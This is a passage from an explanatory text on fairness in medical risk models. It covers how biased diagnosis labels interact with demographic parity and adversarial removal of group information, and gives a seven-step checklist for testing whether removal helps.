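Parity determines how many people a model flags in each group, but not whether it flags the right ones. If doctors missed cases in group a at random, the patients with the highest scores in that group are still the most likely to be ill, and a lower threshold will find many of the missed cases. If doctors missed everyone with one unusual symptom, the model learns to treat that symptom as harmless, and under parity it will fill group a's larger quota with people who don't have it.

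The 660 training runs included a test of this kind, in which half of the ill patients in one group had the label "healthy". An ideal model without group information should have done well. Suppose the groups are the same size and have equal rates of illness. Among patients with clear signs of disease, 100 percent have a recorded diagnosis in one group and 50 percent in the other, so a model without group information would give them all a risk of 75 percent. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would correctly flag all of them, while a model with group information would miss those in the mislabeled group. In practice, adversarial removal brought little benefit, even when the researchers checked it against the correct labels.

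Accepting a loss of accuracy is therefore most justified when there is independent evidence that the labels are unjust and nobody can correct them soon. It is also well justified when equal shares are themselves the goal, as they might be for places in a job training program. For a diagnosis, better labels are usually safer because they can show which patients doctors missed.

### How to test a removal method

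A developer who wants to know whether removal helps can run these tests before using it:

1. Train an ordinary model and an aware model on the same data, with several random starts. Removal should offer some advantage over both. Even where the law forbids using the aware model for decisions, it shows how much accuracy or fairness the removal gives up.
2. Freeze and rescale the representation, then train new attackers on people who took no part in the earlier training. Include nonlinear attackers, and report the highest AUC, both for everyone and among people with the same outcome.
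3. Give each group's true positive, false positive and positive prediction rates next to those of the ordinary model. A table that shows only the differences can hide levelling down.
4. Check calibration in each group as well as overall, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.
5. Use the representation for tasks that played no part in training, including at least one that is unrelated to the original task.
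6. Repeat the tests on data from other places and with different base rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for example, used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, so that they could examine fairness both on familiar data and on data from elsewhere.
7. Measure the true outcome more carefully for a sample of people in each group, and check whether the results change.

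The sixth test can reverse a conclusion. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with unequal ones. The difference in positive predictions grew from 2 to 19 points with full independence, while the difference in error rates fell from 5 to 3 points with independence among people who had the same outcome.

How much each test matters depends on who will use the representation. A hospital with a single diagnostic model can tolerate a leak of sensitive information if patients in every group get accurate, well-calibrated predictions. A company that gives the representation to many teams has less control over how they use the sensitive information that remains, so the tests with attackers and unseen tasks matter much more.
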